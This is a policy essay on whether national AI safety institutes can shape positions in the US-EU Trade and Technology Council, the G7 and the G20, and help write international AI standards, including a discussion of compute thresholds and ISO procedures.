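# The role of AI safety institutes in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, the G7 and the G20

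## What the institutes, the three forums and the standards bodies are

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises its government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments have since set one up or decided to. In 2024 some researchers argued that the institutes could also be useful in diplomacy, because their staff understand how AI models behave and so are well placed to inform their governments' positions in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the G7 and the G20. Institute staff could also help write international standards for AI.

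Governments negotiate with one another in the TTC, the G7 and the G20, and the results are political texts such as declarations, principles and joint statements. Technical standards come from separate organisations with their own members and rules. Officials who negotiate G7 declarations usually have no say over the text of a standard and will probably never meet the engineers who draft it.

### What an institute does

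The British institute came first and shaped many of the others. Ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* overview. The ministerial foreword to its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), compares the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) lists the institute's three core functions as evaluating advanced AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and helping others exchange information.

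An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the UK institute's early work tested whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that a user could turn to harm, whether it could take sequences of actions on its own that people would find hard to control, and whether users could get past its safeguards. The research function covers more basic questions, such as how to build a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Information exchange means sharing the findings with ministers, companies and other institutes.

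Araujo and colleagues studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave. They divided the work slightly differently, into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation part of all three. Standards were not among the UK institute's core functions, and the British government had left setting AI standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. Japan's institute, by contrast, planned to examine evaluation methods and create standards, and announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The claim that "institutes" could help set standards therefore fits some of them much better than others. The UK institute was not the obvious candidate, although it had published the most evaluation work by 2024.

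None of the first-wave institutes can order a company to do anything. Araujo and colleagues think this has helped them, because a body with no power to regulate can stay small, hire experts quickly and avoid political fights. But lacking that power also makes an institute dependent on the firms it studies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make developers share their models and relies on their goodwill. It gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its government status probably still gives it some leverage. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher rules if they refuse, which is plausible, though they offer no direct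 evidence.

The exception is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) treats it as the EU's safety institute, but with legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the Office is not really an AI safety institute, because the Commission designed it around the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties later. The Centre also expected the other institutes to guide regulation but not make it. Still, the Office evaluates models and represents the EU when the institutes meet, so it is hard to exclude. It can also fine companies, while the other institutes rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

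### From Bletchley Park to the Network

The UK institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and took the name AI Safety Institute in November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it would work "in lockstep" with an American counterpart. She also described the partnership as a beginning of work to develop safety standards, so the institutes have aimed to influence standards since they were founded.

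The United States placed its AI safety institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Japan opened its own in February 2024, and the EU AI Office started work the same year.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They intended to make their testing methods compatible, to share information about models where appropriate, and to "promote the development and adoption of international standards". As the summit opened, Raimondo announced plans for a global network of institutes and a first meeting in the San Francisco area, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

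That meeting took place in November 2024 and produced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its ten founding members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Germany and Italy, both G7 members, had signed in Seoul but did not join the Network in their own right. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul.

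In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), members set four priorities: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They referred to "interoperable principles and best practices" but did not use the word "standards", which the leaders had used six months earlier. One missing word is weak evidence, but the members did describe a more modest task than the leaders had. The US institute was the network's first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

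In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the changes he announced narrowed its scope and added a team on criminal misuse.

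The US institute changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would replace it, still inside NIST. CAISI kept the job of evaluating models for national security risks under voluntary agreements, and it was to help industry develop voluntary standards. But the department also gave it two international duties. CAISI must represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it must work with another part of NIST to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. These duties give the institute a written role in trade talks and standards, but that role is to advance one country's interests, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of the institutes as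 a neutral scientific community.

The Network was the last to drop "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, as ministers announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members were still the same when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

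More governments may set up institutes. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government expects the institute to work with foreign partners towards common standards, but has not yet decided its mandate, its relationship with other agencies, or what happens when its researchers find a serious risk.

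### How the three forums work

| | TTC | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the EU | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | 19 countries, among them China, India, Brazil and Russia, plus the EU and the African Union |
| Who negotiates | Cabinet-level US officials and European commissioners, with working groups of officials under them | Leaders' envoys, ministers and their officials | Leaders' envoys, ministers and working groups, with finance ministries on a parallel track |
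| What comes out | Joint statements and roadmaps | Leaders' and ministers' declarations, principles, codes | Leaders' and ministers' declarations, principles |
| Members that also sit in the Network | Both | Five of the seven countries, and the EU | Seven of the 19 countries, and the EU |

The United States and the European Union set up the TTC in 2021 to coordinate on trade and technology. The US Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the Trade Representative co-chaired it with two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission. They met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, and ten working groups of officials did the preparatory work between meetings. One group dealt with technology standards, including those for AI.

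The Trade and Technology Council formally places the institutes closer to the ministers than any other forum does. The US institute answered to the Commerce Secretary through NIST, and the EU AI Office is part of the Commission. But when the ministers held their sixth meeting, the US institute was five months old and the EU AI Office was still being set up.

The G7 and the G20 have no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year, chooses the priorities, hosts the meetings and usually writes the first drafts. Each leader appoints an envoy, called a sherpa, who spends the months before the summit negotiating the text that the leaders will approve there. Ministers for digital affairs, trade or finance hold their own meetings and issue declarations that officials prepare in advance. In the G20, working groups do much of this preparation, and the presidency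 has wide discretion over which groups meet and what they discuss.

A new G7 or G20 chair can move AI up or down the agenda within weeks. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to a government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

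The G7 is a small group of wealthy democracies, most of which have an institute, so its members can agree on fairly specific language. Critics object that it involves so few people. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the June 2026 G7 summit, where heads of state met technology executives, with a scientific panel on AI that all 193 UN member states had established. The G20 partly answers that objection and, unlike the G7, includes China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control over AI, but only with the support of both the United States and China. Both forums work by consensus, so any member can block a sentence, and a G20 text that the United States, China, Russia and the EU can all accept will tend to be general.

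The declarations these forums issue record what governments intend to do, and nothing the forums issue is law. No parliament ratifies a declaration, no court hears complaints about it, and a government that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment. The TTC's chairs stated at the outset that each side remained free to regulate as it saw fit. A commitment made in any of the three forums gains legal force only if a member writes it into its own law. Otherwise, a new government can stop honouring it.

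The texts are still useful because governments often use them to settle shared vocabulary and expectations before anyone legislates, and civil servants cite them later when they draft rules at home. But an institute that shaped a G20 declaration would have influenced a statement of intent, and would still have to wait for somebody to act on it.

### How a technical agency can get in

Governments hold the seats in all three forums, so an institute has to work through its own government, most simply by briefing the negotiators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is well placed to do this because it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and lists shaping global policymaking among its aims. However, the sherpa who negotiates for the head of government also hears from the foreign ministry, the trade ministry and the treasury, and little of an evaluation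 result may remain after it has passed through all of them.

Briefings also leave few public traces, which makes claims about them hard to check. After an international meeting on AI security in November 2026, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Burnham had offered UK AISI's expertise and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had cited the expertise of the Japanese institute. Both leaders evidently think their institutes have influence abroad, but neither remark shows that institute staff had briefed anyone or changed any text.

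Institute staff can also join the national delegation to a working group, where officials negotiate the details. CAISI's duty to represent US interests internationally would cover this. Joining a delegation gives staff more influence than a briefing does, because they can object when someone proposes a technically unsound definition. Participant lists or minutes, where governments publish them, would show whether institute staff took part.

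Outside bodies become involved in a forum's work most visibly when ministers give them a task. A ministerial declaration can ask a named body to produce a report, a test or a reporting system by a certain date, and anyone can then check whether it did. When G7 members wanted to track how companies applied the Hiroshima code, they worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that has a permanent staff and decades of experience with such requests. The Network is harder to instruct because it grew out of the separate series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, and neither the G7 nor the G20 has authority over it. The G7 has still had some influence on the institutes. According to NIST, Network members built their 2024 approach to risk assessment partly on progress made through the Hiroshima process.

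### Standards, guidance, codes and law

Politicians use the word "standards" loosely. Raimondo spoke of safety standards in 2023, and the British and Canadian governments agreed in 2026 to collaborate on interoperable standards for AI security. In either case, the word could have meant several kinds of document, which differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts under its own rules on consensus and voting. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or law requires it.

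A best practice document is guidance that experts or agencies agree on without going through a standards body. The Network completed its first in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document advises independent evaluators on how to choose tests and make results comparable. Such guidance is quicker to write and easier to revise than a standard, but its influence depends on the reputation of the experts or agencies that produced it.

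In a code of conduct, companies or governments set out how developers should behave. The G7's example is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. Governments at the 2024 Seoul summit also backed it, in a declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. No regulator will act against a developer just for breaking the code, even if the developer promised to follow it.

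A regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, is binding law. The Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two sets of standards bodies matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies such as the British Standards Institution. In Europe, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC write the standards that support EU legislation, including the AI Act.

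In the EU, a voluntary standard can acquire legal effect. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that sets out in detail how to meet a requirement in the Act. If the Commission accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to prove that it meets the requirement. Control over the wording of such a standard therefore matters much more than control over a paragraph in a communiqué.

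Institutes mostly work at the stage before standards are set. Araujo and colleagues distinguish setting standards from developing them, which means finding out what works and turning it into repeatable procedures. They found that most of the institutes' work in 2024 was development. NIST has since organised a way to pass material from development to standard-setting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a task group in the agency's AI consortium will write "zero drafts" of standards on testing and evaluation, for submission to the private sector-led standards process. A committee then controls the text and can rewrite or drop it.

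## The case for institutes as technical advisers to their governments

Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet argued in *AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes are "uniquely positioned to contribute to their governments' efforts" in the TTC, the G7 and the G20. They added that the institutes could help set international standards. They published the article on 29 July 2024 on OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy, under a disclaimer that the opinions were their own and not necessarily the organisation's.

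The claim takes up two sentences, at the end of a list of ways in which institutes could improve international coordination. They could also help countries build technical capacity, work out common thresholds for regulation, and contribute to an international report on AI safety modelled on the UN climate panel's reviews. Variengien and Martinet do not argue for the diplomatic role separately, but the rest of their post contains most of an argument for it. It has four premises:

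1. Officials who negotiate in these forums do not know enough about what advanced AI systems can do.
2. Institutes do know, and they are public bodies.
3. Governments that share evidence about a risk disagree less about how to handle it.
4. Governments that agree on the evidence can write more precise texts, which are easier to carry out.

Public status matters because, as Variengien and Martinet point out, some evaluations touch on national security and only government bodies with the right authorisation may run them. Equally good engineers at a university would never see the results a negotiator needs.

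An expert workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had produced similar ideas earlier that month. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reported in the workshop memo, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, that participants saw the institutes as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of third parties, and thought a network might coordinate this work internationally. Participants also discussed how institutes should handle classified material. Martinet was one of the memo's eight authors, so it adds less support than an independent source would. The participants also met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so readers cannot tell whether anyone from an institute or a foreign ministry agreed.

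The workshop and the OECD.AI post barely cover how the forums themselves work, but Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They oppose a single world regulator for AI and prefer many overlapping forums, on the model of the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails. In their account, ideas spread from forum to forum. For example, Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016, the OECD took the project over and adopted principles in 2019, and the G20 then based a declaration on those principles. If Kerry and colleagues are right, an institute that gets a good idea into one forum may see it spread to the others without sending anyone there.

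Brookings, which published the article, lists Meta and Microsoft among its donors, and both companies have an interest in avoiding a central regulator. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

### From a test result to an agreed text

An institute's advice has to pass through officials and negotiators before it has any effect. Suppose that UK AISI finds that testers can get past a new model's safeguards on biological weapons within a few hours. Its staff brief officials in their department, who work with other ministries to turn the finding into a negotiating position that developers should let outside experts attack a model's safeguards before release. British negotiators propose this in the G7, and after some bargaining the members agree on a sentence. Ideally the sentence also returns the work to technical experts by giving a technical body a task, such as writing a common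 procedure for these tests within a year.

An institute may never be able to share a finding. Developers often regard such results as commercially sensitive, and governments may classify them, so staff may have to leave out the details that make a result convincing. Limited access to models can also prevent staff from getting a result at all. Even when staff can speak freely, a one-page summary has little room for context. If an attack took "a few hours", for example, that figure depends on who the testers were, which version they attacked and what they counted as success.

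More is probably lost once other ministries have had their say. A recent American decision shows how small a technical agency's role can be. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a category of "covered frontier models" with advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to fall into the category. The three had to consult NIST on the scheme as a whole. But the order does not name NIST among the bodies the director is to consult about the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI at all. This was a domestic decision, but an American negotiator who wanted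 to discuss such thresholds abroad would have good reason to consult the NSA first.

Other governments then have to accept a proposal whose evidence they may not have seen. They can ask for a softer verb or insert "where appropriate". Finally, the text may assign no task, or assign one to a body that has no clear way to accept it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a request for the Network to clarify what authorities and levers it had and how it would work with existing international bodies.

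The later stages can work. Kerry and colleagues trace how the US and the EU agreed in the TTC in 2023 to develop a code of conduct for advanced AI. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers, and the G7 based the Hiroshima code on them. The OECD completed its reporting system for the code in 2024, so a political text did lead to a task that a technical body carried out. But G7 leaders adopted the code two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, so governments managed most of this before the first institutes existed. The episode is good evidence that one forum can take up another's ideas, but it gives no reason to think institutes are needed for that.

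### Two thresholds, ten times apart

Variengien and Martinet suggested that institutes could jointly define compatible compute thresholds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. It is convenient for regulators because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 training operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The threshold was still in force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

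Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, has estimated the training compute of the largest models. Four of its estimates show how the two thresholds applied in practice.

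| Model | Estimated training compute | Relative to the EU line (10^25) | Relative to the former US line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 times the line | About a fifth of it |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 times the line | About two-thirds of it |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 times the line | 1.5 times the line |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times the line | 4.6 times the line |

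Epoch AI has high confidence in its estimate for Grok-3, less in those for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and gives estimates for 25 of them, of which only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10^26. Grok-3 came out first, in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The general American threshold may therefore never have covered a released model, although some of the eight without an estimate could have crossed it. Companies also had to report on models they were still training.

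Institutes could help with some of the technical problems with these thresholds, such as counting the compute used to train a model. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI used the method to estimate Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so with an error of typical size, the true total could be below the EU threshold. Institutes could agree on which operations count and check developers' figures.

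They could also study how well compute predicts what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Epoch AI did not apply its benchmark method to "reasoning" models, which do extra computation while they answer, because the usual relationship between training compute and performance may not hold for them.

The American order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and Article 51 has no equivalent. Whether a biological model a thousand times smaller than the general threshold can be dangerous is largely a factual question, so a joint test by American and European institutes might have changed someone's mind.

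The tenfold gap between the general thresholds, by contrast, looks more like a difference in attitude towards industry than a different reading of the evidence, although neither provision explains its number. Both governments counted the operations used to train a model, and the count for GPT-4 was the same under either rule. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 depended on how many companies a government was willing to burden, and on whether it was more worried about missing a dangerous model or burdening the makers of a harmless one. The US applied its rule to fewer models than the EU did, even though its duty was lighter, since companies only had to report.

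The gap can also be expressed as time. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months. In effect, the US was prepared to wait about 17 months longer than the EU before its rule applied to the leading models. An institute could have told ministers which models would arrive in that time and roughly what they would be able to do, but not how long to wait.

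Both governments expected to revise their thresholds. The American order told the Commerce Secretary to replace the figure with more detailed technical conditions, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary. Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the EU AI Office should consult scientists and other experts about this. Developers can also contest the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to what their model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Without revision, the thresholds will soon be too low. Epoch AI expects that regulators will have to deal with a large number of qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. Keeping the thresholds up to date is steady technical work, and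 an institute is well suited to it.

A transatlantic agreement on thresholds is probably harder to reach now than it was in July 2024. The US no longer has a general compute threshold to compare with the EU's. Order 14409 relies on classified tests of cyber capability. It provides for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention allied governments. The EU's rules are binding, whereas the order expands voluntary oversight of developers and stops short of licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

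### How well the premises hold

Negotiators need technical help, and it is scarce. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes a small community of government staff with credible expertise in AI safety, and many forums competing for its time. That supports the case for using institutes, but an evaluator who spends a week preparing for a G20 working group is not testing models that week. Negotiators can also get help elsewhere. Kerry and colleagues credit the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group with its own expert panels, with the common understanding on which the G7 has relied. Institutes can add most on narrow and recent questions, such as whether the newest models can carry out a cyber-attack unaided.

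The claim that the institutes' position is unique is harder to accept. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) also lists in-house expertise and government status among their strengths, but security agencies have both, as the NSA's role under Order 14409 shows. When Variengien and Martinet wrote, three of the seven G7 countries (France, Germany and Italy) had not announced a dedicated body, so they had no institute to consult. A public adviser is also not necessarily neutral. CAISI has a duty to represent American interests, so a European official who hears its evidence on a European rule will reasonably wonder whether it left anything out.

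The argument depends mostly on the claim that shared evidence leads to agreement, and the support for that claim is thin. Kerry and colleagues say that a common understanding of AI has helped the G7 and the OECD reach consensus faster. This is plausible, but they do not compare the G7's progress with what it would have achieved without that understanding. Scientific agreement may also be slow to come. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change, and more entangled in geopolitical tensions and national strategic interests. Even agreement on the science may not settle policy disputes. Governments have broadly accepted the main findings of climate science for decades and still argue about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

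It is easier to defend the more modest premise that governments which accept the same test no longer have to argue about its result, even if they still disagree about what to do. The Future Society, a think tank, suggested in *Safer together* that members of the Network could recognise one another's evaluations, so that a test by one institute would gain credibility with all of them.

Governments often leave a text vague on purpose. A government that cannot get its way will accept "appropriate testing" because it can later decide for itself what is appropriate, and better evidence does not remove that motive. Precise numbers also go out of date. An adviser's most useful addition to a declaration may be a clause that names who will keep its technical terms current, as Article 51 of the EU AI Act does for the EU's threshold. Whether institutes have changed the wording of any text in these forums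 has to be checked against each forum's record.

### When governments disagree about interests

The main objection is that many disputes in these forums have little to do with facts. When officials from the British Foreign Office and Home Office met academics in April 2026 to discuss AI governance, they talked about "weaponised interdependence" and about protectionism in the technological competition between the US and China, according to BISA's *Policy Lab on governance and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Interdependence is weaponised when one country uses another's reliance on its chips, software or networks to put pressure on it. Evaluating a model cannot settle who should control the supply of advanced chips. An American trade official could also accept every finding behind an EU rule and still oppose the rule because American companies would bear most of the cost.

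Supporters can accept much of this. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that interests matter, and they expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and much narrower common ground in larger groups. But they think national interests and legal traditions complicate aligning regulation more than they complicate work on risk and safety. An institute can be useful without reconciling American and European views of regulation. It can concentrate on dangers that no government wants, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, and on showing ministers when their disagreement rests on a mistake.

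A further and seemingly stronger reply is that governments often do not know their interests until someone explains the facts. A minister might oppose compulsory testing as a burden on domestic companies, then learn that a foreign model can find serious flaws in the software that runs her country's power grid. Her interests have not changed, but she may now have a reason to want testing rules that bind everyone.

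These replies work best in the G7 on questions of testing and risk, because the members are allies and most have institutes that can check one another's results. They are weaker for the trade disputes that came before the TTC, and weaker still in the G20, where China, Russia and India are outside the Network and would be hearing evidence from institutes that answer to other governments. Judging by the compute thresholds, questions of fact can be the smaller part of a dispute even among allies.

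Advisers also need the trust of governments other than their own. The Future Society warned that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could lead institutes to stop working together, and it advised the Network to engage with the UN selectively to protect its independence. An institute that keeps its distance from politics will persuade foreign delegations more easily, but it may have little say in its own government's position.

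## The case for institutes as makers of international standards

Variengien and Martinet wrote only that institutes could help set international standards for AI. Kristina Fort, who also co-wrote the study of the first three institutes, argued the point at length the same year in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Institutes employ technical experts, so they can bring results from their own tests to the people drafting a standard. As government bodies they have some credibility, and they already work with one another across borders. They can also bring together companies, academics and campaigners at home, which Fort calls convening power, and then represent the public interest abroad. Fort adds that ISO and the IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards, most of which are paywalled, whereas an institute does not depend on royalties and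 could publish its work for free.

Most of this makes an institute a good adviser. It is less clear that an institute should decide what a standard says, though Fort thinks institutes could act as standards bodies themselves "under the right circumstances". She admits that they had done little on standards by August 2024 and would need more staff and more experience of standardisation. Staff who are good at testing models may not know how to get a standard through a committee.

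### Three groups of countries

Fort mainly asks which countries should write the standards together. She compares three possible groups on responsiveness (how quickly the group can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether outsiders will trust it) and expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul statement | High | Low | High | Testing, measurement and company processes, such as safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
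| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Company processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical interfaces; Fort's example is shared methods for interpretability |

The Seoul group would give institutes the most power, because they would set standards for their own countries through the Network. Fort expects a small group with similar values to work quickly. She also hopes other countries would copy the results, much as companies outside Europe often follow EU rules. The group could later submit its standards to ISO and the IEC. But China might reject standards written by a club of mostly rich democracies, and the existing standards bodies might resent the competition. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate from their governments. The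 American institute has since gained a larger role in standards, but its instructions to ensure US dominance of them are hard to reconcile with a model that depends on members having similar goals.

In the group with China, institute staff would become negotiators. China had no official institute in 2024, so Fort suggests counterparts such as the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that tests AI models. If China disliked being outnumbered by American allies, the United States and China could meet alone. Fort expects closed talks without industry, civil society or most of the world, but she considers this group more legitimate than the Seoul group because other countries would probably adopt whatever the two largest AI powers agreed on. That reason seems to concern influence more than legitimacy, which she defines partly as involving a broad range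 of people.

Fort thinks the main obstacle is American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations. China endorsed the G20's Carolina Principles in September 2026, but non-binding guidelines are much easier to agree on than a test procedure.

Institutes would have least power in the ISO/IEC subcommittee, where they could only advise their country's standards body. This is also the easiest place to start. By August 2024 the subcommittee had already published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more. Fort rates its expertise as low because national standards bodies are generalists that depend on outsiders for technical knowledge, and the outsiders with most to offer often work for AI companies. An institute could give these bodies the same knowledge without the commercial interest. Interpretability, the study of why a model produces the answers it does, is an odd example of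 a standard for this group, since Fort reports that NIST thought the subject needed more basic science before anyone standardised it.

She recommends using all three groups at once, with institutes active in each so that the results fit together. Her ratings are her own judgements, with no stated scoring method, but the trade-off between speed and breadth is real. Staffing may be a bigger problem for her plan, because the same few experts would have to serve on three sets of committees while also testing models.

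### Who gets a say in the Network

Two think tanks addressed the membership question shortly before the Network first met. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Guest had mentored Fort's project, so where the two papers agree, they do not independently support each other.

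Adan and colleagues want the Network to build agreement on good practice, which standards bodies could then use. They say the Network is not a standard-setting body itself. Their preferred first topic was safety frameworks, in which AI companies explain what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. There was little agreement at the time on what these frameworks should contain. Several companies had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one, but about six months later, as far as Adan and colleagues knew, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done so.

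One proposal would give the Network three tiers of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and access to everything the Network shares. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could be observers on particular projects. China could join as an associate, or individual Chinese research bodies could be observers. Companies could only be observers, because critics already accuse institutes of being too close to them.

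CSIS would instead give members influence in proportion to the money, staff and expertise they contribute, which in 2024 meant that the US and UK would lead. New members would have to show they could contribute, and other countries could take part through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS openly says that this would serve American interests, because the Network's practices would mostly affect US companies and a seat beside the EU AI Office would let American officials influence norms that the EU might later apply to those companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, funded the CSIS report.

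Both plans favour the countries with the most capacity. Kenya, a founding member, had not said by late 2024 whether it would set up an institute, so it might have had no vote under the IAPS plan and little influence under the CSIS one. That may be reasonable for a research group, but it is a problem if the group wants its work to become an international standard, because ISO gives every country an equal vote.

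### How ISO and the IEC make a standard

A text goes through up to seven stages, which ISO/IEC (2026) set out in a new joint rulebook. The rulebook was due to take effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*. "Participating members" are the countries active in a committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time and vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores a topic that may not be ready | Up to 24 months |
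| Proposal | A national body or other authorised proposer asks to start a project | Normally a 12-week vote; two-thirds of participating members voting must agree, and in a large committee at least five must supply experts |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | Until the experts reach consensus |
| Committee | Countries comment and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks a round; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
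| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote | 12 weeks; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks; same majorities |
| Publication | The central office publishes the standard | Within 6 weeks |

Developing an international standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi based on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. The normal voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks, or almost nine months, not counting the time spent writing. A committee can save some time by skipping the committee stage, or the final vote if the enquiry draft passes without technical changes. But at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, the compute used to train the largest language models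 rises about elevenfold in 18 months.

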